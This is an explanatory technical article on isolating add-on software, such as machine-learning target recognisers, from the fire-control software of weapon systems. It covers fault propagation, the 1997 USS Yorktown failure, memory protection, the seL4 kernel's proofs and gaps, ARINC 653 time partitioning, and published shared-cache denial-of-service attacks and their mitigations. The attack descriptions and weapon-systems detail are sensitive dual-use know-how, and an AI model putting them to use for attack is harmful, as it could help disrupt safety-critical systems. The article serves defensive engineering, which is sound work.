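# Isolating Add-on Software in Weapon Control Systems

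## Add-on software in weapon systems and how its failures spread

A weapon control system is the hardware and software that aims, arms, releases or guides a weapon, and the vehicle functions they depend on, such as electrical power, navigation and propulsion. Armed forces increasingly run other software alongside it, such as programs that pick out vehicles in camera images or plan routes around air defences. Much of this newer software uses machine learning, and much of it comes from companies that did not help build the core system. Isolation means confining such a program so that if it crashes, runs late or comes under an attacker's control, it does not harm anything outside itself.

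A weapon control system works in a sequence of steps. Sensors such as cameras, radars and laser rangefinders measure where things are. Tracking software combines successive measurements into an estimate of one object's position and speed, and a person or a program decides what the object is. The system then calculates where to point, allowing for range and for the movement of both target and vehicle, and motors turn the weapon to that position. Before release, interlocks check that the weapon is armed, that it is not pointing into a forbidden sector and that an authorized person has consented. A guided weapon also needs target data before launch and often corrections in flight. An error in an early step carries through to the end unless a later step catches it.

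An add-on module is software that its maker supplies or updates separately from the core system. Its host is the core software and the computer on which the module runs. On the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones that fly alongside crewed fighters, the module and the airframe may come from different companies. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* reported that in February 2026 a drone built by Anduril switched from Shield AI's mission software to Anduril's own during a flight. The Air Force keeps this mission autonomy separate from the flight autonomy that keeps the aircraft safe and stable, so it expects to update the mission autonomy often. US planners want a similar separation inside munitions. Open Arsenal's *Weapon Open System Architecture (WOSA)* describes a government-owned design that separates guidance software, airframe and sensors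 so that any vendor can replace one of them, but it gives no figures for the promised savings.

Forces want to change modules faster than the core because the things that modules deal with change faster. An enemy repaints its vehicles or fits new decoys, and last year's recogniser starts to miss them. The ballistics have not changed at all. (Speed has its own hazard, since one faulty update can reach a whole fleet.)

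Certification, however, can rule out quick updates. Rushby (1999), in *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration and NASA, described how aircraft makers had traditionally given each function, such as the autopilot or the autothrottle, its own computer. Faults rarely crossed from one function to another because the functions shared so little. But each extra computer added weight, took up space, and needed power, cooling and maintenance, so designers began moving several functions onto one shared computer. Sharing gives faults new ways to spread, and if a fault in a minor program can bring down a vital one, the minor program needs the same scrutiny as the vital one. On a weapon where a fault in the target recogniser could bring down the firing software, every retrained version of the recogniser would need the same testing as the firing software.

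### An invented example: the gun mount

In an invented example, a motorised gun mount on an armoured vehicle has a fire-control loop that runs every 20 milliseconds. Each pass reads the mount's position and the vehicle's motion, works out where the barrel should point and sends commands to the motors. A third-party target recogniser runs on the same computer. It reads camera frames and suggests aim points up to ten times a second, or at most once every five passes of the loop. An operator must consent before the gun fires.

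The recogniser only needs to receive frames and output aim points. It does not need to access the motors, the firing circuit or the loop's memory, but on an ordinary computer with no protection between programs, nothing stops it from doing so.

### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that people mix up in everyday speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, gives the usual definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the established or supposed cause of an error.

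Suppose the recogniser's programmers reserved room for 32 objects per frame. This is a fault, and it stays dormant until a frame contains more than 32 objects. With 33, the program writes one entry past the end of its table and corrupts a stored value. The corrupted value is an error. It does no harm if nothing reads it, but if the recogniser uses it to compute an aim point, the aim point comes out wrong and the recogniser has failed. For the fire-control loop, this failure is an external fault, and the same sequence can begin again in the host. Fault containment means stopping the sequence at the border between the recogniser and the host.

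Avižienis and colleagues point out that an outside fault can do harm only if the receiving system already contains a weakness that lets it in, which they call a vulnerability. They call a malicious outside fault an attack. The same chain therefore describes both a programming slip and an intrusion, although the two differ greatly in practice because an intruder searches for the vulnerability.

### Four ways a module can harm its host

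Failures spread most directly through memory. A program that writes to the wrong address can overwrite the host's instructions or data. The recogniser's 33rd entry, for example, might overwrite the limits on how far the mount may turn. Rushby briefly reports that this kind of accident happened on the Phobos I spacecraft, where a keyboard buffer overflowed into the memory of a critical flight-control function. He adds that the program that does the damage may keep working normally, so a test of the recogniser alone could miss the fault. He also notes that a function that misbehaves is often worse than one that stops. A gun mount with corrupted turning limits, for instance, is more dangerous than one that doesn't work at all.

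A module can also do harm without writing anything, by keeping the processor busy. Some inputs make a calculation run longer than its designers allowed for, and a program caught in an endless loop never finishes. In a control system, a correct answer that comes late can be as bad as a wrong one. If a crowded frame ties up the gun mount's processor for 60 milliseconds, the fire-control loop misses three passes. A mount turning at 30 degrees a second that keeps following its last command swings a further 1.8 degrees in that time, which shifts its aim by about 16 metres at a range of 500 metres. Taking the processor back does not always fix the problem, because the late program may still be holding a device or a block of data that other programs need.

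Shared devices are the third route by which failures spread. Two programs can usually read the same sensor without harm, as Rushby observes, but if a device accepts commands, a faulty program can order it to do something dangerous or leave it unusable for every other program. His example is the Clementine spacecraft, where a software fault sent garbage over an unsupervised data line and a device on the line treated it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. The motors and firing circuit on the gun mount raise the same concern.

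The fourth route is bad data sent through the proper channel. The recogniser may report an aim point in the wrong place, a number outside any sensible range, or a correct position that is out of date. A vehicle crossing at 15 metres a second moves 1.5 metres between one suggestion and the next, and 15 metres if the suggestions stall for a second while the loop goes on using the last one. Barriers around memory, processor time and devices can close the first three routes without closing this one, because the host is meant to use the data. The receiving program therefore has to check what it gets. Rushby's rule for shared memory is to assume that the sender can write anything, anywhere in the shared area, whenever it is running.

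### The USS Yorktown, 1997

The best-known naval case is a failure aboard the cruiser USS Yorktown that began with a single bad number. The Yorktown was the US Navy's test ship for Smart Ship, a programme to reduce crews by running ship functions on commercial computers under Microsoft's Windows NT. The Canadian supplier CAE had fitted its Standard Monitoring and Control System to monitor and control the propulsion, fuel and electrical machinery. Although this machinery does not fire missiles, a warship is unfit to fight if it cannot move.

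On 21 September 1997, during manoeuvres off Cape Charles, Virginia, the Yorktown's system failed to show that a fuel valve was closed. In the Navy's version, reported in Route Fifty's *Navy* (1998), a petty officer trying to correct the reading typed a zero into a database. According to an admiral's memorandum written a month later and reported in Route Fifty's *Software glitches leave Navy Smart Ship dead in the water* (1998), the computers could not divide by the zero, the database overflowed, and every console and remote terminal on the ship's network crashed. The ship lost control of its propulsion and lay dead in the water for about two hours and 45 minutes. The 27 remote terminals were separate computers, but this gave no protection because they shared a network and a database. Anthony DiGiorgio, a civilian engineer who serviced Navy control systems, complained of "very little segregation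 of error when software shares bad data".

Almost everything beyond that outline is disputed, including how the ship got home. According to the first press report, DiGiorgio said that the Yorktown had to be towed into Norfolk. In Route Fifty's *LETTERS TO THE EDITOR* (1998), he denied having said this. Navy officers insisted that the ship returned without a tow, although an official of the Aegis programme said that tows had followed other failures. Rhea (1998), in *Smart ship*, instead describes two losses of power of about 30 minutes each. He may have combined separate events, since Route Fifty's *Smart Ship inquiry a go* (1998) quotes the ship's former captain, Richard Rushton, on two earlier losses of propulsion between July 1995 and June 1997.

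The larger dispute was over what to blame for the crash. DiGiorgio and the Aegis official blamed Windows NT. The Navy blamed human error, and the official in charge of its inquiry said that the cause looked so far like "a basic programming problem". Route Fifty's *Control-system designers say newer version could have prevented LAN crash* (1998) gives CAE's account. The company said that it had done a job in eight months that usually took about three years, that the ship had sailed without the usual formal testing and certification of the software, and that newer versions would have stopped a zero from causing an overload. CAE had a commercial interest in promoting the newer versions, but Rushton, who had commanded the ship until June 1997, confirmed that the Navy had deliberately left out the normal safeguards on data fields while the installation was unfinished. Official reviewers had missed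 the danger. An operational assessment in March 1997 found no major deficiencies, and two days before the crash a fleet report stated that the ship met all its mission requirements.

Under the definitions above, the typed zero was an outside fault and the missing check was the vulnerability that let it in, so "human error" and "programming problem" describe two parts of the same failure. Neither explains why the other computers also went down. Accounts variously describe a database overload, a database overflow and a buffer overflow. An overload would suggest that the machines ran out of capacity, while a buffer overflow would suggest that one program wrote over memory it should not have touched, and those problems call for different remedies. The case is good evidence that a bad entry can disable functions far from where someone made it, but weak evidence for any particular remedy.

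### The words for confinement

A *sandbox* is a confined space in which a module runs with only the resources and permissions the host gives it. Each permission, called a *privilege*, is a specific right to read, write, use a device or issue a command. A sensible sandbox for the gun mount's recogniser would grant two privileges, one to read camera frames and one to write aim points into one small area of memory.

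A *partition* is a share of memory, devices and processor time that the system reserves for one piece of software and closes to the rest. Rushby's test of a good partition is that its software behaves and performs the same whatever the software in other partitions does. He concedes that the test needs an exception for data that partitions are supposed to exchange, such as an aim point. A *hypervisor* is software that runs several operating systems on one computer, each in its own virtual machine. With one, the recogniser could run on its own full copy of Linux while the fire-control loop ran on something much simpler.

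All of these barriers are themselves made of hardware and software, and the parts that must work correctly for the isolation to hold form the *trusted computing base*. Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, and the less a system can cope when the thing it depends on fails, the greater the trust. This is why the size of the trusted computing base matters. Rushby notes that if an ordinary operating system keeps the partitions apart, the separation depends on a great deal of code. If a minimal core keeps them apart and each partition brings its own operating-system services, the separation depends only on that core and the hardware beneath it, so engineers have far less to get right.

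## Limiting which memory, devices and functions a module can use

Most processors powerful enough to run a target recogniser contain a memory management unit (MMU), a circuit that checks every address a program uses. When the gun mount's recogniser shares a chip with the fire-control loop, a correctly configured MMU prevents the recogniser from writing to the loop's memory.

### A stray write, step by step

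The MMU divides memory into pages, typically of 4,096 bytes each. Programs use virtual addresses, which the MMU translates into real locations in the memory chips using a page table. The kernel, the innermost part of the operating system, prepares a separate page table for each program. If the recogniser writes to virtual address 20,500, the MMU splits the address into page 5, which starts at 20,480, and an offset of 20 bytes. If the table assigns page 5 to block 812 of the real memory, the write lands 20 bytes into that block, at location 3,325,972. Each page table entry also records whether the program may read the page, write to it or execute instructions from it.

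If a bug sends the write to page 9, for which the recogniser's table has no entry, the MMU cannot translate the address, and the processor abandons the write before any memory changes. The processor records the offending address, switches into a privileged mode and jumps to a routine in the kernel. This is called a page fault. The Linux kernel usually ends the program. seL4, a very small kernel developed in Australia, suspends the program and sends a message to a supervising program, which can restart the suspended program or leave it stopped.

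The loop's memory is not listed in the recogniser's table, so no address the recogniser uses can reach it. The recogniser cannot add an entry because it cannot write to the memory that holds the table, and only code in privileged mode can switch the MMU to a different table.

This protection applies to whole pages, so it can stop a module from writing to another module's memory but not from corrupting its own. The recogniser in the earlier example had room for 32 objects and wrote a 33rd. If each entry takes 64 bytes and the list starts at the beginning of a page, the 32 entries fill 2,048 bytes and the 33rd lands in the second half of the same page. The recogniser owns that page, so the MMU raises no fault. The loop's memory is undamaged, but the recogniser may then report a wrong aim point.

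### Devices that write to memory directly

Page tables also control access to devices. A device's control registers usually appear as memory addresses, so a program can command the mount's motors only if its page table includes the page that holds the motors' registers. The kernel prevents the recogniser from commanding the motors by leaving that page out of the recogniser's page table.

However, the MMU checks only the addresses that the processor uses. Cameras, network cards and graphics chips often use direct memory access (DMA), which means they write to memory themselves so that the processor doesn't have to copy every frame. The device's driver, the program that operates it, writes a memory address into one of the device's registers, and the device writes its next batch of data to that address. If the driver gives the wrong address, a camera may write a whole image over the fire-control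 loop without causing a page fault. An attacker who controls the driver can choose the address.

An input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits which memory each device can access. It sits between the devices and the memory and checks the addresses each device uses against that device's table. On the gun mount, the camera's table would contain only the buffer that holds its frames. Trusted software has to fill in these tables, and a mistake in them can give a device access to memory it should not reach.

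*seL4* (Heiser, 2026), an overview by one of the kernel's developers, describes how LionsOS, an operating system that runs on seL4, uses an IOMMU. Designers can run an unmodified Linux driver in its own virtual machine, and the IOMMU prevents the driver's device from accessing other components' memory. Heiser advises against reusing drivers this way for safety-critical devices because a Linux driver depends on so much other code. For one Ethernet controller, the native LionsOS driver has 569 lines of code and the Linux driver has 4,775, not counting the rest of Linux.

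### The separation kernel

The MMU and the IOMMU enforce whatever tables the kernel writes, so the isolation depends on the kernel. Rushby (1981) argued in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* that designers of secure computers were using kernels for the wrong purpose.

Military computers of the time often relied on a kernel that enforced one rule across the whole system, such as a ban on information flowing from a higher classification to a lower one. Ordinary work often conflicted with the rule. A program that managed a shared printer had to run at the highest classification to read everyone's files, but the rule barred it from deleting the less secret files after printing them. Designers exempted such programs from the rule, but then had to verify them along with the kernel, and no one had worked out exactly what to prove.

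Rushby proposed starting from a design in which each function has its own machine and wires run only between machines that need to communicate. One of his examples was a device that encrypts traffic between a computer and a network, with one component facing the computer, another facing the network, and an encryption unit between them. The two components also need an unencrypted line for packet headers, and faulty software could leak secret text over it. The software on the computer's side was too large to verify, so the design places a small checking program, which he called a censor, on that line. The two components may then communicate only through the encryption unit or the censor, and the censor is the only software with a critical security task.

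A *separation kernel* reproduces this arrangement on one processor. Each program runs as though it had its own machine, and declared channels replace the wires. The programs at the ends of a channel control what may pass through it. The gun mount is structured much like the encryption device. It has a large recogniser that no one can fully verify, a critical loop, and one narrow line between them.

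### Capabilities

The kernel needs a record of who may use which channel or page. For each resource, most operating systems keep a list of the users who may access it. seL4 uses capabilities instead. In *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues define a capability as a reference to an object combined with a set of access rights to it. One program might hold the right to send on a channel and another the right to receive. Programs can refer to the kernel's objects only through capabilities, which the kernel keeps in its own storage, so a program cannot forge one. To stop another program's thread (a sequence of instructions that the processor is running), a program must hold a capability for that thread.

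The difference matters when one program acts on behalf of another. Suppose the gun mount has a logging service that can write to any file, and the recogniser asks it to save a log over the file that holds the mount's turning limits. Under the usual lists, the operating system checks the logging service's rights and allows the write. Security engineers call this a confused deputy attack. With capabilities, the recogniser would have to pass the service a capability for that file, which it does not have. Heiser claims that every mainstream operating system and almost every commercial embedded one is open to such attacks. He has an interest in the comparison, but the weakness does follow from checking the rights of the program that carries out the request instead of the one that made it.

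Capabilities also protect the kernel's memory. On many systems, a program can use up memory that other programs need by making the kernel create more and more objects. After seL4 starts, it gives all free memory to the first program, which divides it among the rest. When a program has the kernel create an object, such as a new thread, the memory must come from that program's own share. The recogniser can therefore use up its own memory but not the fire-control loop's. The owner of a capability can also revoke it at any time, which cancels any rights passed on from it. To remove the recogniser from the system, the managing program revokes everything it gave the recogniser.

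### The recogniser's permission list

The recogniser's permission list allows it to read camera frames from one buffer and write aim points to one message channel, a small block of memory that the fire-control loop reads. It may also use its own code and working memory, but nothing else, so it cannot access the camera's controls, the network, the files, the motors or the firing circuit.

The recogniser can only read the frames, because the operator may be looking at the same images and a faulty recogniser should not be able to alter them. The message channel is a block of memory so that the loop can read the latest aim point on each pass without waiting for the recogniser. The loop should copy the message before checking it, because otherwise the recogniser could change the numbers between the check and their use. A recogniser that runs on a graphics chip needs more permissions, and the IOMMU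 has to restrict that chip's memory access too.

Even a short list of what a module can use can become a long list of kernel settings. Klein and colleagues describe a small quadcopter whose mission computer needed tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, where one mistake could break the isolation. Engineers described the components and the connections between them, and a tool called CAmkES generated the detailed settings. If the gun mount used such a tool, a reviewer could check a diagram with a handful of boxes and arrows.

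### Two theorems about seL4

A permission list is only as reliable as the kernel that enforces it. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of C, and in 2009 its developers finished a machine-checked proof that the code does what its specification says. Heiser says the work took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C. He adds that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long would take roughly a hundred times the effort. This is a strong reason to keep file systems, networking and drivers out of the kernel.

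Code can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is bad. In *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, Sewell, Winwood and colleagues therefore proved two further theorems about an access policy, which sets out what rights each component has over the others.

*Authority confinement* means that no component gains more rights than the policy allows, however the system runs. If the policy gives the recogniser access only to the camera frames, the recogniser cannot later gain access to the motors by exchanging capabilities with other programs.

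*Integrity* means that a component can change only the data that the policy lets it change, even when it makes requests to the kernel. In an example from Klein and colleagues, component A's only right over component B is to send it messages. Outside itself, A can change only the contents of B's message buffer and the state of B's thread, for instance from waiting to running.

Together, the theorems mean that the recogniser's permission list cannot grow and that its writes stay within the list. But this protects the loop only if the policy is correct. If an engineer mistakenly gave the recogniser write access to the loop's memory, the theorems would still hold, but the loop would have no protection. The theorems also don't show whether an aim point is right.

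A later theorem covers confidentiality, meaning that a component cannot learn another's data without permission, but it excludes timing channels. Two programs that share a processor usually share its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data, and one program can sometimes infer what the other has done by timing its own reads. Sison's September 2026 conference talk, *Where are we with Time Protection*, treats proof of protection against such leaks as unfinished work. The omission matters more for a mission planner that holds secret routes than for a recogniser that must not move a gun, because integrity does not depend on closing timing channels.

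### What the proofs leave out

seL4's proofs also take certain things for granted. The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*, from the organisation that maintains the kernel, lists about 340 lines of low-level assembly code on Arm processors, about 1,200 lines of start-up code, the routines that manage the caches, and the hardware itself. It also lists DMA. The proofs assume that devices which write directly to memory are absent or behave correctly, and they carry over to a real system only if engineers also verify the drivers of any such devices. An IOMMU reduces the danger in practice, but according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified versions takes one into account. On the gun mount, the barrier between the camera and the loop's memory would therefore rest on ordinary review and testing.

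Faults turn up in the parts that the proofs leave out. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports no violation of the specification in verified code since 2009, but defects in every category of unverified code. In July 2026, the Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* announced a fix for a fault that let a program crash the whole system on 32-bit Arm processors. The fault also affected verified versions, because it was in cache routines that the proofs assume are correct. A program needed the right to rearrange memory mappings to trigger it, and the usual construction tools do not give components that right. With its short list, the recogniser could not have caused the crash, even though neither the proofs nor the tests had found the fault.

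The same release fixed a worse flaw in an unverified version for Intel-type processors, where a malicious virtual machine and the program managing it could together run their own code inside the kernel. Version 17.0.0 followed later in 2026, after an audit of the code outside the proofs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting several of the faults.

The guarantees also differ between processors. The table combines the Foundation's May 2026 list with its later announcement that Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the verification work, had completed the security proofs for 64-bit Arm.

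| Processor and version | Supports virtual machines | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | No | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 32-bit Arm with virtual machines | Yes | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Proved | Proved | Proved in 2026 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Proved | Proved | Proved |
| 64-bit Intel-type | No | Proved | Not listed | Not listed |

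The 64-bit Arm version is the natural choice for a recogniser that needs its own copy of Linux, because it is the only version in the table with both virtual machines and all three proofs. Virtual machines made those proofs harder because some of their data sits in processor registers and may still be there when the kernel switches to another program, as Barry (2026) explained in a talk on the work. The July 2026 release fixed a fault of this kind, in which one virtual machine could overwrite a register value belonging to another.

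A larger limitation is that all of these proofs apply only when the kernel runs on a single processor core, and computers that run image recognition usually have several. If the gun mount's designers ran one copy of seL4 across all the cores, they would be relying on a kernel that closely resembles the verified one but is not covered by its proofs.

### Comparing the ways to isolate a module

seL4 is also hard to use. It has no file system, network software or device drivers, and Heiser himself calls it "the assembly language of OSes". He says that most successful deployments involved either its creators or companies that had hired several graduates of their university, although newer systems such as LionsOS are meant to make the work easier. Suppliers of recognisers, meanwhile, usually write for Linux. Designers therefore also consider other kinds of barrier.

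| Method | What the module shares with the host | What must work correctly | Speed | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate computer | Network, power and sometimes sensors | The link and the program that receives its data | Full speed, but data must cross the link | The whole computer boots |
| Separation kernel | Processor, memory chips and kernel | A small kernel, its settings and the hardware | Small cost at each crossing between partitions | The kernel's supervisor reloads one program |
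| Virtual machine | Processor, memory chips and hypervisor | The hypervisor, which may be small or very large | Near full speed for calculation, slower for some devices | A guest operating system boots |
| Container | The whole operating-system kernel | That kernel and the software that creates containers | Near full speed | One program starts |
| WebAssembly | A process and the operating system beneath it | The WebAssembly runtime, its compiler and usually the operating system | Some cost for translation and checks | The runtime resets a block of memory |

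The restart column leaves out the time a recogniser takes to load its trained model. All five methods require this loading before the recogniser can work, and for a large model it may take longer than starting the program.

Separate computers share the least, but separation helped little on the Yorktown, where a network and a database connected 27 terminals. Separate computers also add weight and use more power, so some designs combine methods. The quadcopter that Klein and colleagues describe has one computer for flying and another for the mission. On the mission computer, seL4 confines the camera software, the Wi-Fi link and other untrusted programs to a virtual machine running Linux. The virtual machine cannot send directly to the flight computer. It connects only to a small trusted program that handles encryption and forwards only authenticated commands from the ground. Boeing engineers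 applied the same approach to an uncrewed helicopter, which testers then attacked in flight.

If the recogniser crashes the copy of Linux in its virtual machine, the fire-control loop keeps running. But some hypervisors are part of a full-sized operating system, in which case the loop depends on all of that operating system's code.

In *Ringmaster*, Habeeb and Chen (2026) protect the critical program instead of confining the untrusted one. They put the flight-control software of a small drone in TrustZone, an area of Arm processors that the hardware shields from the main operating system, in this case Linux. A vision program under Linux could send the flight controller only high-level objectives, and if Linux stops responding, the controller keeps the drone stable. In tests on a Raspberry Pi 4B, a cheap single-board computer, the design reduced data throughput by 0 to 3% compared with ordinary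 programs. The result suggests that this kind of isolation need not slow a system much. The security case is weaker than seL4's, because the researchers tested their software but did not prove it correct, and they did not address attacks through shared caches and competition for memory.

WebAssembly builds the barrier in software. It is a compact instruction format that a program called a runtime translates for the processor it is running on. Each module gets its own block of memory, and the runtime prevents it from accessing anything outside that block. The module can call outside functions only if the host program has supplied them. A WebAssembly recogniser might receive only two, one to fetch a frame and one to submit an aim point, so its list of functions would also be its list of permissions. This approach suits small modules that change often, but is less suitable for a recogniser that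 needs a graphics chip, because the host must then supply many more functions, each of which could contain a mistake.

Containers are the most familiar of these methods to commercial software suppliers and offer the weakest barrier. A container is an ordinary program, or a group of programs, that can access only part of the computer's files and resources. All the containers on a machine share one kernel, usually Linux, so a flaw in that kernel can let a program escape into the host or other containers, which engineers call a breakout. Flaws in the privileged software that sets up containers can also cause breakouts, and developers have repeatedly had to fix both kinds of flaw.

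The size of Linux makes further flaws likely. Heiser uses a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines of code, which would mean 10,000 to 30,000 bugs in ten million lines. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines. By the same rule, a kernel of 10,000 lines would have 10 to 30 bugs before any proof. This comparison overstates the gap, since much of Linux is drivers that a given computer never loads. Heiser also cites a public list showing about ten critical Linux exploits a year, though not all would help a program escape a container. On the gun mount, containers could reasonably keep a supplier's own programs apart inside the recogniser's virtual machine. They should not be the only barrier between the recogniser and the fire-control loop, because the loop would then depend on the whole Linux kernel.

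## Sharing processor time, memory and graphics chips

A recogniser that never touches the fire-control loop's memory can still make the loop miss its deadline by keeping the processor busy. A processor core, the part of a chip that carries out instructions, runs only one program at a time, and the MMU does not limit how long a program runs.

Designers could give the loop a higher priority, so that it interrupts the recogniser whenever it is due to run. But a high-priority program that overruns takes time from every lower-priority program, and someone has to rank every supplier's software. Avionics designers often use a stricter arrangement that fixes each program's share of processor time in advance.

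### The ARINC 653 schedule

ARINC 653 is an avionics standard for operating systems that run several applications on one computer. *Beyond Source Compatibility* (Zaeske, Siegl and colleagues, 2026) traces its development from 1990 to the release of its main part in 1997. Commercial operating systems such as VxWorks and PikeOS implement the standard, which can be used for software of any criticality, up to the most rigorous level in civil aviation.

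The designer divides the processor's time into windows and assigns each to a partition. Only that partition runs on the processor during its window, as *On the benchmarking of partitioned real-time systems* (2020) explains. All the windows fit into a period called the major time frame, which repeats. Within its own windows, a partition can run several tasks in order of priority. These tasks share memory, which lets a supplier organise its recogniser as it likes but also means that a fault in one task can corrupt the others.

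On the gun mount, the major time frame is 20 milliseconds.

| Time in each cycle | Partition | Share of the processor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8 ms | Fire control | 40% |
| 8 to 10 ms | Input, output and monitoring | 10% |
| 10 to 20 ms | Recogniser | 50% |

Fire control works out where the barrel should point. The next partition sends the commands to the motors, collects new sensor readings and checks that the other partitions are still working. The recogniser gets 10 milliseconds per cycle, or 50 milliseconds over the five cycles between its suggestions. That is just enough to keep up ten suggestions a second if an ordinary frame takes 50 milliseconds to process. A crowded frame that takes 60 milliseconds needs time in a sixth cycle, so the aim point arrives 20 milliseconds late. Without the schedule, the same frame made the fire-control loop miss three passes.

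### When the recogniser loops forever

Suppose a bug sends the recogniser into an endless loop 14 milliseconds into a cycle. The recogniser keeps the core until the 20-millisecond mark, when a hardware timer set by the kernel interrupts it. It can't cancel the timer because only privileged code can do that. The kernel then saves the recogniser's state, switches to the fire-control partition's page table and starts fire control on time. Ten milliseconds later, the kernel resumes the recogniser, which wastes another window. The loop could continue for hours without fire control missing a pass.

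However, the recogniser stops sending aim points. The host has to detect this and stop using the last one it received. ARINC 653 includes a health-monitoring service to detect and respond to such faults. Until something stops or restarts the recogniser, it wastes half the processor's time.

The timer can't prevent every delay. If it goes off during an uninterruptible kernel operation, the switch comes late, so designers keep such operations short and allow for them in the schedule. A device that the recogniser started may also keep writing to memory by DMA after the window closes, which can slow fire control's access to memory.

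### Worst-case execution time

The 8-millisecond window is only useful if fire control always finishes within it. Engineers therefore need its worst-case execution time, the longest that the software can take on a particular processor. This is hard to establish because the time varies with the software's inputs and with whether its data is already in the cache. Engineers can calculate a limit from a model of the processor, or time many runs and add a margin. Even on one core, the recogniser slows fire control by filling the cache with image data during its own window, so fire control has to fetch its data from the slower main memory at the start of the next cycle. Realistic tests have to include that delay.

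Suppose the gun mount's engineers find that fire control needs at most 5 milliseconds when the other cores are idle. The window is 8 milliseconds, so fire control still finishes in time even if it takes up to 1.6 times as long.

### Why separate cores are not enough

Running fire control on one core and the recogniser on another would prevent either program from taking the other's processor time, and the recogniser could use all 20 milliseconds of every cycle. But cores on the same chip usually share a cache and the connection to main memory, and heavy use of either by one core can slow the others.

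In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) measured how much a program can be slowed by others that share its cache. They used four small computer boards, including the Raspberry Pi 2 and 3. They ran a "victim" program on one core that repeatedly read data small enough to fit in the shared cache, and attack programs on the other three that wrote to arrays too large for it. The attack programs had no special privileges or access to the victim's memory, and their main loop was only a few lines long. On the Raspberry Pi 3, the victim took up to 346 times as long as it did alone.

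The cause was the cache's small "writeback buffer", which holds modified data displaced by new data until the chip can copy it to main memory. If the buffer fills up, the whole cache stops accepting requests, even for data it already holds. The victim then waits hundreds of processor cycles for something that normally takes a few. Simulations supported this explanation, since a larger buffer reduced the delay.

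The researchers also tested ordinary benchmark programs. The table applies their slowdowns to the gun mount's 5-millisecond calculation, which has to finish in 8.

| Program under attack | Board | Protection | Slowdown | A 5 ms calculation would take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache-reading test program | Raspberry Pi 3 | None | 346 times | 1.73 seconds |
| Worst-affected vision benchmark | Raspberry Pi 3 | None | 81 times | 405 ms |
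| Worst-affected vision benchmark | Odroid C2 | None | 32 times | 160 ms |
| Worst-affected general embedded benchmark | Raspberry Pi 3 | None | 5.4 times | 27 ms |
| Cache-reading test program | Raspberry Pi 3 | Write limit of 100 MB/s | 1.34 times | 6.7 ms |
| Cache-reading test program | Raspberry Pi 3 | Write limit of 50 MB/s | 1.2 times | 6 ms |

Every unprotected case in the table would miss the deadline. The tests used cheap boards under deliberate attack. A recogniser working as intended would rarely write to memory so intensively, but one under an intruder's control easily could. The effect also varied greatly between chips. The Raspberry Pi 2, which has an older core design, showed no significant slowdown under the same write attack, so results from one processor are a poor guide to another.

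### Cache partitions and bandwidth budgets

Partitioning the cache among the cores did little to protect the victim when Bechtel and Yun tried it on the Raspberry Pi 3. With this method, the operating system chooses memory pages so that each core's data goes into its own part of the cache, where other cores can't displace it. The share of the victim's requests that missed the cache fell from about 20% to 0.3%, but the victim was slowed about as much as before because the cores still shared the buffers. Seven of the eight benchmark programs were slower under attack with partitioning than without it. Bechtel and Yun later developed stronger attacks that also exploited how the system laid out data in main memory (*Memory-Aware Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore Real-Time Systems*, 2020).

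Limiting how fast each core could use memory did work. MemGuard, an addition to the Linux kernel, tracks each core's cache misses using a counter built into the processor. When a core reaches its limit for a short interval, such as a millisecond, MemGuard holds it back until the next interval. The original version counted reads and writes alike, so a limit low enough to stop the attack would also have slowed programs that mostly read. Bechtel and Yun gave writes a separate, lower limit, which produced the results in the last two rows of the table. The slowdown in the worst-affected vision benchmark fell from 81 times to 1.2 times.

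Most of the ordinary programs tested ran almost as fast under these limits, but a recogniser might not. A colour image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels takes up about 6.2 megabytes. Writing one copy to memory takes 62 milliseconds at 100 megabytes a second and 124 milliseconds at 50, which is longer than the recogniser has between suggestions. The gun mount's designers would have to shrink the images, accept fewer suggestions or let fire control slow down more.

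Researchers are still refining these limits. *Revisiting MemGuard Overhead* (2026) re-examines MemGuard's overhead and cites newer designs such as MemPol, which regulates memory use from outside the cores at intervals of microseconds. Shorter intervals matter because a core can use up a whole millisecond's budget in one burst. Some designs combine cache partitions with reserved bandwidth on a single chip, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) did in *THE USE OF THE SIMPLEX ARCHITECTURE TO ENHANCE SAFETY*.

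Other recent work tries to predict interference. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) estimates how much each program that might run on another core adds to a given program's worst-case time, using small benchmarks such as a binary search. *Interferences within a certifiable design methodology for high-performance multi-core platforms* (2026) measures interference by running a program alone, running it again beside programs that overload the cache or main memory, and dividing the second time by the first. Doing this throughout the program shows which regions of code slow down most.

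Updates to add-on modules make it harder to predict how much those modules will slow fire control. An estimate made for one version of a target recogniser may not hold for the next. A memory bandwidth budget limits every version equally, so it suits software from outside suppliers better than prediction does, provided that engineers test fire control while the other modules are using their whole budgets.

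### Evidence for aviation authorities

The US Federal Aviation Administration set out the evidence it would accept for civil aircraft in advisory circular AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024). This non-binding guidance covers chips with at least two active cores where the chip or any software on it falls into one of the three most demanding of aviation's five assurance levels. The European regulator, EASA, issued its counterpart, *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors*, in 2022.

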